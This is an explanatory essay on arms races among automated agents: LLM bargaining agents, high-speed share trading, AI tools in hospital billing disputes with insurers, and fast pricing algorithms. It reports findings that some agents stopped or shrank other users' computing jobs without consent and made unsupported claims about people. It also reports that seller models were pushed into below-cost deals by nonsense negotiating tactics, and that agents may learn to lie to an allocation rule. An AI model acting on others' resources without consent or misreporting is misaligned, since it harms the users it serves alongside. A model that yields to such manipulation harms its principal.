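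In 1,000 games between two copies of GPT-5 without these tactics, neither side ever accepted a deal worse than walking away. Against them, a GPT-5 seller took a loss in 0.5% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. The researchers suspect that models have learned to resist familiar pressure but not nonsense, so they politely engage with it.

At a rate of half a percent, a buyer who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one sale below cost. The attempts may also be very cheap, since a thousand chair negotiations in the MIT competition cost about 39 cents in model fees, though stronger models cost more. The rates also leave out price cuts that stay above cost, such as when an argument moves the price from 6 dollars a bean to 4.10. A program that blocks sales below cost would not prevent these cuts either, so the seller would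 need a better negotiator or a fixed price.

### Does the value grow or only move?

In the chair sale, 50 extra points of dominance were worth about 4 dollars to an agent on a completed sale, and 50 extra points in its counterpart cost it about 4 dollars. As in an arms race, neither entrant gains if both write tougher instructions. In the table sale, by contrast, 50 extra points of warmth in an agent went with a gain of about 6 dollars for that agent, and 50 extra points in its counterpart went with a further gain of about 13 dollars, because fewer talks failed.

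Among the 157 people who competed in both rounds, the average agent became less warm and more dominant in the second, although dominance had not helped in the first. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. Companies that see how their agents rank against others could also make them more dominant even when it doesn't help.

The results for the trained buyer show more directly where the money goes. Suppose that every product offers a surplus of 100 dollars. The scores and deal rates that Liu and colleagues report then imply roughly the following division:

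| Seller | Buyer | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Lost in failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | Untrained Qwen3-30B | 18 | 56 | 27 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.4 | 40 | 52 | 8 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | Trained Qwen3-30B | 77 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 18 | 73 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained Qwen3-30B | 41 | 34 | 25 |

Training a bad negotiator creates value. The untrained Qwen buyer lost more than a quarter of the surplus in failed talks, partly because it broke its own budget, and training cut the loss to 8 dollars. But a GPT-5.4 buyer closed as many deals with the same seller as the trained buyer did, so the trained buyer's advantage over it came entirely from the seller's share. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer earned 23 dollars more than a GPT-5.4 buyer did, the seller earned 39 dollars less, and 16 dollars of surplus were lost because a quarter of the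 trained buyer's deals failed.

A buyer's principal would still choose the trained agent, since 41 dollars is more than 18, even though that choice makes the joint result worse. Liu and colleagues trained only the buyer, but a seller that can lose 39 dollars has a reason to train as well. If the seller learns to refuse more offers, more talks will probably fail. In Tullock's contest, the only waste is what the two sides spend, but here the lost deals would add to that waste.

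Training that helps a seller find the right buyer can increase the total surplus. In the bicycle example with three buyers, a sale to the first creates a surplus of 20 dollars and a sale to the third creates 50, so finding the third buyer adds 30 dollars, however the two then divide the total. The same training also teaches the seller to take more of that larger sum, so the buyer may get little of the gain.

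Giving each user a separate agent can also waste value when nobody has trained the agents to bargain hard. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In 77 scenarios, the users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. They were not bargaining over a price, and their wishes left room for sensible compromises.

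The coordinator did better than the teams in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result for the shared computing budget, compared with 30% for teams whose agents could message each other and 7% for teams whose agents couldn't. For the code queue, the coordinator achieved 92% and teams with messages achieved 81%. At the clinic, the gap depended on the model and on how the information arrived. GPT-5.6-sol teams came within four points of their coordinator when patients gave all the facts in one call, but fell 36 points behind when the facts came over several calls.

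Much of this loss came from inaction and haste rather than hostility. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, agents often committed to an order before reading their messages. A user's special request had almost always been sent to the committing agent, but that agent had it in view when it committed only 47 to 67% of the time.

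GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, presumably because it freed computing time for more valuable work, though at the expense of the users whose jobs were cut. In more than half of the group-order runs with Claude models, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person. A Claude model did the counting, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its counts against human judgments.

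Fairly simple changes closed much of the gap. Firmer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above their coordinator's 84.3%. For the group orders, the researchers re-ran failed attempts with a program that blocked the purchase until the agent had read all its messages. With this program, 73% of the failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when they were re-run without it.

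A buyer and a seller cannot share a coordinator so easily, because it would have to decide how to divide the surplus and each side would want to influence it. The mediator in Yang and Nyarko's experiment avoided most of this difficulty by stepping in after the two sides had agreed on a price. But a marketplace could adopt the message rule now, because making an agent read the other side's last message before it commits favours neither side.

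## High-speed share trading: a measured arms race

A rule that makes an agent read its messages before committing also slows it down, and in some markets a slower program loses the deal to a faster one. Researchers have measured this best in share trading. The programs there only send orders to buy, sell or cancel, so they cannot argue, bluff or threaten in words. But bargaining agents have the same incentive to keep outspending rivals, and the rule that decides whose order counts when several arrive almost together is important for them too. An LLM agent's acceptance, like a share order, usually takes effect at once, so a seller's agent that leaves an outdated offer open to several buyers could lose money just as a share trader can on an outdated order.

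### A race for a stale price

Many shares trade on several exchanges. On each exchange, firms called market makers keep offers open to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference, called the spread. Suppose a market maker on exchange B offers to buy a share at $9.99 and to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01. Heavy buying on exchange A then pushes the price there to $10.05. The news takes 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) to reach B, where the $10.01 offer is now out of date, or stale.

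The market maker's program sends a cancellation. Five other firms have seen the same price change, and their programs send orders to buy at 10.01. Exchange B handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order arrives 5 microseconds before the cancellation, the rival buys 1,000 shares at 10.01 and can sell them at 10.05. It makes 40 dollars, the market maker loses 40, and the other four firms get nothing. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

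If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker cancels in time in only one race out of six, so it loses an average of 33.33 dollars per race. As a sniper, it would make an average of 6.67 dollars. It will keep its offers open only if the spread earns it at least 40 dollars per race. If there are ten ordinary trades of 1,000 shares for every race, each trade has to contribute 4 dollars, or 0.4 cents a share. Ordinary investors, who take no part in the race, pay this through a wider spread.

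### Why faster technology did not shrink the prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchange. Even if all six firms learn the news at the same instant and own identical equipment, an exchange that handles messages one by one has to put one firm first, and that firm gets the 40 dollars. If all six buy faster computers, each still has one chance in six, so their spending cancels out, as in Tullock's contest. Here it can also use up the entire prize, because one chance in six of winning 40 dollars is worth about 6.67 dollars, and each firm has reason to spend up to that much per race on speed.

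Budish and colleagues examined a price gap that opens many times a day between futures on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index, traded in New York. The two prices move together over minutes, but one can move a few milliseconds before the other. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical time available to exploit the gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the profit from each opportunity stayed about the same, according to the Richmond Fed's summary by Romero (2015), *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. Firms had to react more than ten times as fast to make the same profit on each opportunity. Budish and colleagues estimated the total profit available from this one pair at about 75 million dollars a year.

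### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data include the trade that won a race but not the orders that lost it. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) therefore used the London Stock Exchange's own message records, which the UK regulator had requested. The records cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages on the shares of 350 large companies, including purchase orders that arrived after the offer was gone and cancellations that came too late. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

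A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares. The percentage depends on how close together two attempts must be to count as a race, and it rises to 44% under the broadest definition, which allows gaps of up to 3 milliseconds.

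The average prize in a race was only about 2 pounds, and about a fifth of races were unprofitable when the researchers compared the price paid with the market price one second later. Three firms won about 55% of races and six won 82%. Those six also made 87% of the losing attempts, so they were mostly racing one another. An advantage of a few microseconds takes the whole prize in a speed race, whereas it was unclear in bargaining whether a small advantage in skill is enough to take nearly everything.

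The six fastest firms made about 80% of the trades that exploited an open offer during races, but supplied only 42% of the offers that others exploited. Slower firms supplied the rest. In the example above, a slow market maker loses every race and needs 40 dollars per race to break even, the same amount a fast one requires to keep offers open. The slow firm can therefore stay in business at the same spread, but it earns nothing from the races.

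Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that the races cost 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of the total value traded, or 42 pence on a 10,000-pound trade. If only the trades outside races bear the cost, the figure rises to 0.53 basis points. Investors paid just over 3 basis points in effective spread, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17%, provided that market makers passed on the whole saving. The researchers point out that a household would hardly notice the difference, but a fund that trades a billion pounds of shares a year would save about 53,000 pounds.

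Extended to share markets worldwide, the estimate comes to about 5 billion dollars a year, with a range of 2.3 to 8.4 billion. This is the least certain figure in the study, because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange to markets with different rules and participants. It is also an estimate of how much firms can win by being faster, not of how much they spend trying. Most of that money is wasted if firms spend nearly as much as they stand to win, but much of it is profit if rivals struggle to match the speed of a handful of firms.

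### What slower traders lose, and what speed gives them

Traders who can't pay for a direct connection to each exchange see prices later. In the United States, they can use a consolidated feed that combines prices from all the exchanges. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites measurements from 2015 and 2016 in which this feed arrived about 1,128 microseconds after a price change, while direct feeds took tens of microseconds. With that delay, users of the consolidated feed would have learned of a change long after a typical London race was over. The feed has since become faster.

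The loss is easiest to see in dark pools, private venues that hide orders and copy their prices from a public exchange. When the public price moves, the copied price is stale until the update arrives. Aquilina, Foley and colleagues (2023) found in *Sharks in the Dark* that at least 4% of trades in UK dark pools were at stale prices, and that high-speed firms were on the winning side of 96 to 99% of them. The losing side lost 2.4 basis points on each of these trades. The losses came to about 4.2 million pounds in 2014, which is small for the share market.

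Later studies use more recent data but could not observe the losers of each race. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, studied more than a year of trading in one Chicago futures contract and found that the exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. The pattern resembles a race after a trade, but Maciejewski leaves open why the orders arrive so close together. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) reports that gaps between events most often last about 29 microseconds. That is roughly a message's round trip between the exchange and a trader, which leaves the trader's program almost no time to decide anything.

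Speed can also help ordinary investors, because a fast market maker can update its prices before anyone trades against outdated ones, and so can offer a narrower spread. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, tried to separate the two effects. They trained a model on 2009 data that identified high-speed firms, then used it to estimate such firms' activity in 8,314 US shares from 2010 to 2023. An increase of one standard deviation in fast trading that takes up other people's offers was associated with 38% wider spreads, while the same increase in fast trading that supplies offers was associated with 28% narrower spreads.

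These findings are associations, and interpreting them as causal requires assumptions that the researchers could not test. They do suggest that slowing every firm down would be a crude remedy, because it would also slow the firms whose speed makes trading cheaper.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange collects the orders that arrive during the interval without showing them to anyone, then matches them at a single price. An order gets no priority for arriving earlier in the interval.

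In the example, suppose the news from exchange A arrives halfway through an interval. The market maker has 50,000 microseconds left, which is plenty of time to cancel its offer. Even if it fails, its 1,000 shares go to the highest bidder, and five firms that know the shares are worth 10.05 will bid the price up to about that level, so the market maker loses almost nothing. A firm that is 5 microseconds faster than the others gains only if the news arrives in the last 5 of the interval's 100,000 microseconds. That happens once in 20,000 times, so hardly any firm would build a faster link for that advantage.

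The main objection to periodic auctions is that no trade, and therefore no new price, can occur between them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of trading rules, reviews the theory behind this objection. If news arrives on a schedule, auctions can follow the same schedule, but most news that moves prices arrives unpredictably. The best trading frequency is then far higher than the frequency of news, because traders need to be able to respond soon after each piece. Shortening the interval between auctions keeps prices more current but brings back part of the race for speed.

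Taiwan provides the best natural experiment. Its stock exchange ran batch auctions for years, cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and switched to continuous trading in 2020. According to a study that Aldridge cites, the switch made small and medium-sized companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate, with little effect on the accuracy of large companies' prices. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in the smaller companies lost more. These results count more against slow auctions than against the proposal by Budish and colleagues, because Taiwan's five-second interval was fifty times as long as the tenth of a second they propose.

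European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. A 2019 review by the European regulator ESMA found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions followed prices set elsewhere. The auctions may protect their users, but they can't show whether a market with only auctions would find good prices by itself. Aquilina, Foley and colleagues found that both batch auctions and trading at random moments reduced losses from sniping in UK dark pools, but the same limit applies to those results.

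### Speed bumps

Other exchanges have kept continuous trading but added a short delay. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, while its own software can update orders that follow the market price. If news of a price change and a sniper's order reach IEX at the same time, the software can update the stale price before the sniper's order comes out of the coil. The protection fails if IEX receives the news more than 350 microseconds after the snipers do.

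A delay does not always help. In 2017, the exchange NYSE Amex introduced a 700-microsecond round-trip delay on messages to and from its traders. Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that, in its shares, fast trading that takes offers fell by 2.8% and fast trading that supplies them fell by 4.6%. They also cite a study that found wider spreads afterwards. A plausible reason is that when a delay holds up market makers as long as snipers, it does not change who arrives first, but it makes it harder for market makers to keep their prices current.

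Such delays also help some trading firms and hurt others, and the firms then fight over the rules. In September 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX's plan to use its delay in options trading. Citadel Securities, a leading high-speed trader and market maker, sued. It denied that latency arbitrage exists in options. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reports that it also argued the rule favours "one sophisticated set of market participants".

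A federal appeals court rejected all five of Citadel's objections in May 2026. The opinion, whose opening appears in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), puts investors' losses from latency arbitrage at more than 5 billion dollars a year. But according to Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, the court largely deferred to the SEC on whether the problem exists and whether the remedy works, so the ruling is weak evidence on either point. The clearing house OCC (2026) announced in October that it would settle the new exchange's trades. The delay's effect on options prices will take time to measure.

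### Who gets the item when many agents want it

Aldridge argues that markets of AI agents are about to face the same design problem. Agents now have open standards for connecting to tools, making payments and proving their identity, but none of these determines who gets an item when many agents want it. Unless a marketplace chooses another rule, the item will probably go to whichever agent accepts first, and principals will then have a reason to pay for speed.

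Aldridge wants marketplaces to adopt explicit allocation rules, but does not recommend batch auctions as a general solution. In Aldridge's model of share trading, batch auctions do worse than ordinary exchanges, and dark pools do best. Aldridge discloses a tie to a company developing a type of dark pool, which is a reason to wait for other researchers to check that ranking.

Aldridge proposes a rule for allocating products among shopping agents that uses neither speed nor price. In a simulation, ten agents competed for ten different headphones. Each agent reported the weight it gave to six features, such as battery life and sound quality. The rule found the main quality on which the headphones differed, ranked both products and agents by it, and matched them in order. When all ten agents wanted high-ranking headphones and only six pairs were above average, the rule detected that it could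 not leave everyone better off than a random draw and made no allocation.

With four less conventional shoppers, the rule achieved 99.1% of the highest possible total value, but one agent did worse than its expected result from a random draw. A search found a false report that would have improved that agent's result. The rule removes the reward for speed, but agents can still sometimes gain by lying, and those trained only on their own results could learn to do so.

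Where the goods have prices, a marketplace for agents could use batch auctions with fewer drawbacks than a stock exchange would face. The main drawback for an exchange is that share prices go out of date between auctions, whereas the value of a pair of headphones barely changes in a minute. A seller could collect offers for a minute and then choose among them, so a buyer whose agent took thirty seconds to respond would be at no disadvantage to one whose agent took a millisecond.

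## Hospitals and insurers automate the dispute over medical bills

American hospitals and insurers use software to dispute how much one owes the other, often after the treatment has taken place. By then neither side can walk away, so much of each side's bargaining strength comes from the work and delay it can impose on the other.

The law professor Michelle Mello and her co-authors called this automation an arms race in the journal Health Affairs. A summary of that article, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large health insurers used AI for some purpose and about 44% used it to decide claims. Mello and colleagues warn that there is little solid evidence on how well these tools work. Most of the available figures come from insurers, hospitals or software vendors, who all have money at stake.

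### From the operation to the payment

Suppose a patient needs an operation to remove part of her bowel. Her surgeon's office asks her insurer for prior authorisation, or advance approval of the treatment. The insurer can approve, ask for more records or refuse. After the operation, hospital staff translate her medical record into standard codes, which place her stay in a payment group with a set price. Say the price is 20,000 dollars without a complication and 26,000 with one. A blood test has shown that she is anaemic from blood loss. If her doctor records that as a diagnosis, the hospital can bill 26,000.

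The insurer can pay the bill, deny it, or pay only 20,000 on the grounds that the record does not support the diagnosis. Paying at a cheaper code is called downcoding. The hospital can then appeal with more evidence, doctors from the two sides may discuss the case, and the hospital and insurer may settle. Doctor visits are billed in a similar way, at five levels of complexity, and levels 4 and 5 pay the most.

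Both sides now have software for most of these steps:

| Step | Provider's software | Insurer's software | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Drafts the request and explains the medical need | Sorts requests and recommends an answer | A clinician at the insurer usually has to approve a refusal |
| Medical record | Drafts the note from a recording of the visit | | The doctor checks and signs the note |
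| Billing | Searches the record for more diagnoses to bill | Flags unusual bills and lowers some payments | Hospital staff check codes, but a payment cut may involve nobody |
| Appeal | Picks promising cases and drafts letters | Helps to write explanations of denials | Staff on both sides |

Few of these tools are full negotiation agents, because a person usually signs the note, the bill or the refusal. But the signature may reflect little independent judgment. Mello and colleagues worry that a reviewer who reads a software-written summary of a case will already have an answer in mind. One lawsuit alleges that clinicians at the insurer Cigna signed off more than 300,000 denials in ten weeks, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to *Humanizing pulmonary care in the era of acoustic artificial intelligence*. The American Hospital Association complains in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that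 some insurers' downcoding programs cut payments without any review of the medical record.

### Software that finds more to bill

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) is the best study of its effect on billing. It compared how billing changed over the same period for 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted a scribe and 867 who did not. The researchers work for the institution they studied but not for a scribe vendor or an insurer.

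Physicians who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, which UCSF puts at a 5.8% increase. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, uses these units to price doctors' work, and at its rates the increase is worth 3,044 dollars a year per physician. Adopters billed only 0.04 more units per visit, or about 1.30 dollars, but they also saw 0.8 more patients a week. For a doctor with 20 visits a week, higher bills per visit would explain 0.8 of the 1.81 units, so much of the gain probably came from seeing more patients. The physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also could not establish whether the extra billing was accurate.

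Vendors advertise about four times as much. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports on a private workshop with hospitals, insurers and developers. It repeats a figure of 1,004 dollars a month per provider from material that the scribe company Suki distributes. Another vendor promises 13,000 dollars a year.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed hospital claims for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. In the tenth of hospitals where complex stays increased most, their share rose from 46.8% in spring 2022 to 59.8% in early 2025, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals. Inpatient costs per member grew by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and the study attributes a fifth of that growth to coding.

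Its main example is anaemia after childbirth. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew quickly, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Wennberg and colleagues infer that the hospitals changed their coding but not their care. But the other hospitals already recorded anaemia in 7.9% of maternity stays, so the fast-growing group started at about half that rate and may have spent part of the period catching up. The study also did not count iron treatment, which doctors use for milder anaemia.

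An audit of one hospital system provides stronger evidence. The share of maternity stays with the diagnosis rose there from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years, and fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria. However, the auditor was an insurer, and it chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

The study links the increase to AI only by its timing. It does not compare hospitals with and without the software, and it cites earlier research showing that complex coding was already rising between 2012 and 2019. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* has a similar problem. At six health systems that had announced AI scribes, the share of new patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points from 2018 to 2024. But most of the scribes arrived late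 in that period, and the coding rules changed in 2021. Trilliant, a data company, thinks better documentation is the more likely explanation.

In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated that more complex coding had cost its member insurers an extra $942 million from 2023 to 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses such as anaemia. Software can find some of these diagnoses from a single laboratory value. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes the association's vice president, Razia Hashmi, as saying that there "may be an element of correct coding". Hashmi still thought it more likely that hospitals were upcoding, which means billing for more than the patient's condition justifies.

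### Insurers pay less

Insurers have begun to respond with automatic cuts. From October 2025, Cigna reduced many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*. Advisory Board (2026) reports that many insurers now reduce bills that look like outliers in this way, and the average difference is about $50.

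The UCSF researchers found no increase in denials among scribe users, but this does not rule out an escalation. Their data end in April 2025, six months before Cigna's policy began, and an insurer can pay a claim at a lower level without denying it. The Peterson Health Technology Institute found that the effect of downcoding on total costs was still unknown. Several insurers had already paused, delayed or withdrawn their policies after doctors objected and state regulators looked into them.

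The insurance group UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA forecasts savings of about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. These forecasts cannot simply be added up as savings for the country, because when an insurer saves money by refusing a valid bill, the hospital loses the same amount.

### Appeals that cost almost nothing

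Until recently, most denials went unchallenged. Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied 20% of in-network claims in 2023, with rates at individual insurers ranging from 1% to 54%. Patients and providers appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, according to *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026*. They appeal more often in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers to cover older people. The Peterson report found that they appeal 12% of refused authorisations there and win 82% of those appeals, so about 10 of every 100 refusals are overturned.

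People tend to appeal when they expect to win, so the 82% does not mean that most refusals are wrong. Federal inspectors checked a random sample of authorisations refused during one week in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's rules.

Cheap appeals could change these numbers a lot. Suppose an insurer cuts $50 from the payment for a visit and an appeal costs $25 in staff time. Appealing is worthwhile only if the practice has at least an even chance of winning. If software can write and send the appeal for $2, a 4% chance is enough. The insurer will then receive many more appeals, including hopeless ones, which gives it a reason to automate its answers. The American Hospital Association's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) reports that a growing number of hospitals are using AI to fight denials.

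Participants in the Peterson workshop in January 2026 described "bot wars", in which automated messages multiply the exchanges over a single prior authorisation. One provider said that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". The accounts are anonymous, and nobody has published a count. Each round of a request costs the insurer 40 to 50 dollars and the provider 20 to 30, about 70 in total. If software halved that cost but the usual request went from one round to three, the total would rise to about 105 dollars. The Peterson report found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

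Automated appeals may also reward stubborn insurers. Mello and colleagues point out that a tool for predicting which appeals will succeed learns from the insurer's past decisions. If an insurer has rejected every appeal over a certain scan, the tool will recommend that the hospital not file the next one. The insurer then gains from having been unreasonable, much as someone who makes threats gains, in Schelling's account, from a reputation for carrying them out.

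Billing increases, payment cuts and automated appeals are all occurring, in what looks like escalation. No study has tested whether each step causes the next, for example whether hospitals code more aggressively after an insurer starts downcoding. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) explains in theory how hospitals' agents could together inflate bills while insurers' agents together deny them, a problem that tests of either side alone would miss, but it contains no billing data. Axios reported in April 2026 that good data for 2025, when scribes spread widely, were not yet available.

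### Better records at old prices

Hospitals have a reasonable alternative explanation for their higher bills. The American Hospital Association points to an ageing population and to simpler treatment moving out of hospitals, which leaves hospitals with sicker patients. By its own count, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. Dai and colleagues add that busy doctors often leave long-standing conditions out of their notes, so a scribe may record real illness that nobody used to bill for. Hospitals also accuse insurers of upcoding. Medicare Advantage insurers receive more for members who look sicker on paper, and a federal advisory commission reported in 2025 that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to them.

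Accurate coding can raise spending without any change in care. In the bowel surgery example, suppose 10% of patients used to have anaemia on their bills and software now correctly finds it in 20%. The insurer pays an average of 600 dollars more per operation for the same treatment, because the 6,000-dollar supplement was set when doctors recorded only some of the cases. Most participants in the Peterson workshop therefore favoured lowering the prices. That would address the cost without anyone having to prove fraud, and hospitals would gain less from searching for further diagnoses.

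Automation can also prevent disputes that neither side wants. Insurers approve most prior authorisation requests, so software could approve the clear ones at once and tell doctors about missing documents before they send the others. If a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physiotherapy, the insurer's system might approve 12 during the visit and list the evidence it needs for the rest. In a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, such a system cut denials for missing information by 68% and appeals by 88%, according to its developer, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. The trial covered only prescription drugs. Such systems would help less where doctors and insurers disagree about whether a treatment is necessary.

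### Patients and practices without the software

Patients pay for the dispute although they take little part in it. If the bowel surgery patient has to pay 20% of her bill, the extra diagnosis costs her 1,200 dollars, unless she has already reached her plan's yearly limit on out-of-pocket spending. Higher bills also raise premiums, and a refused authorisation can delay treatment. Patients could appeal themselves, but Mello and colleagues note that many people cannot understand their denial letters.

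Practices without the software may lose income even if their billing doesn't change. Suppose AI raises the average bill in a region by 3%, and an insurer cuts all its fees by about 3% to compensate. A practice with a scribe earns about as much as before, minus the subscription. A practice that has no scribe and earns 500,000 dollars a year from that insurer loses about 15,000 dollars. Dai and colleagues expect this to happen to late adopters, who miss the temporary gain but still face the lower fees that follow.

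Federal survey data suggest that hospitals without AI tools are more often small, rural or independent. Like small suppliers dealing with a company's chatbot, these hospitals have few staff to spare for a dispute over 50 dollars. Some insurers also compare a doctor's bills with those of similar practices, so accurate bills may look suspicious when the doctor's patients are unusually sick.

### What the law requires of automated denials

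Many insurers must have a medical professional review every denial. Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed clinicians to deny care as medically unnecessary, so software cannot make that decision alone. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Federal rules set some standards for AI in Medicare Advantage, but Mello and colleagues point out that the rules do not require insurers to have a process for meeting those standards. Fewer than a quarter of insurers disclose their use of AI to providers.

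A federal rule requires insurers in Medicare Advantage and several other public programmes to answer urgent prior authorisation requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. By January 2027, these insurers must also let providers' software look up requirements and receive decisions. This should speed up simple cases, but each insurer can still set its own medical criteria. Of more than 5,000 procedures that need approval from at least one of four large insurers, only 3% need it from all four.

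Downcoding reduces the payment for care that the patient has already received, so a rule about refusing care may not cover it. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI downcoding. Dai and colleagues want regulators to make insurers publish their downcoding criteria and allow appeals. For refusals of care, Mello and colleagues propose that clinicians judge complex cases without first seeing a summary or recommendation from an AI tool. This would save less time, but clinicians would have to assess the case themselves instead of just approving the tool's output.

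The federal government is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had mostly not required prior authorisation before. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair expects the practice to spread to private insurers and state programmes if the test succeeds. Bair wants the government to disclose what the algorithms do and to give doctors and patients a practical way to contest the algorithms' decisions.

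## Pricing algorithms that force a slower rival to raise prices

Competing shops can put pressure on each other without exchanging messages, because each can see the other's prices and change its own. If one shop's software responds to every price cut within minutes, its rival soon learns that cutting prices brings in few extra customers. The software then works as an unstated, standing threat. The rival can also work out the software's rule by trying different prices, whereas a bargaining agent's counterparty cannot see the agent's prompt.

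### A rule that makes a high price pay

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, work out how far a fast-pricing firm can force a slower rival to raise its price. The fast firm sets its price with a rule that responds to the rival's price, and it changes the rule only occasionally. The slow firm changes its price less often and cares only about its profit until the next change. This short-sightedness rules out ordinary collusion, in which both firms give up profit today to keep prices high later.

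Suppose two online shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. In Brown and MacKay's numerical example, with sales in thousands of units a day and prices in dollars, each shop sells

1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (its rival's price)

If both shops set their prices at the same moment, each charges 1 dollar and earns 750 dollars a day. If they formed a cartel, each would charge 2 dollars and earn 1,000 dollars a day.

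The fast shop now sets its software to charge 1.93 as long as the slow shop charges 2.15. If the slow shop charges any other price p, the software switches at once to (2 + p)/3, the price that earns the fast shop the most against p.

Under the rule, the slow shop gains nothing by cutting its price from 2.15 dollars, where it earns about 760 dollars a day. If the fast shop stayed at 1.93 whatever happened, the slow shop would cut its price to 1.31 and earn about 1,290 dollars a day. But under the rule, the fast shop responds to that cut by dropping to 1.10, and the slow shop earns only about 750. Cutting to 2 dollars leaves it with about 330. Its best alternative is to charge 1.14, which also earns about 760.

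| | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's profit | Slow shop's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 750 | 750 | 2,250 |
| Cartel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fast shop with the rule | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1,210 | 760 | 970 |

The buyers' gain, calculated from the demand formula, is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay. Buyers do slightly worse than under a cartel, because the fast shop pushes its rival's price above the cartel level to draw customers to itself. Compared with ordinary competition, buyers lose 1,280 dollars a day, while the slow shop gains about 10 dollars a day. "Coercion" therefore refers to the pressure on the slow shop's choices, since the shop doesn't lose money.

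### Why the rule needs both speed and commitment

Prices get near $2 only when the fast shop can both commit itself to a price and react faster than its rival. If it can commit but can't react faster, it charges $1.14 and its rival charges $1.05. If it can react faster but can't commit, it charges $1.05 and its rival charges $1.14. If it can do neither, the result is ordinary competition.

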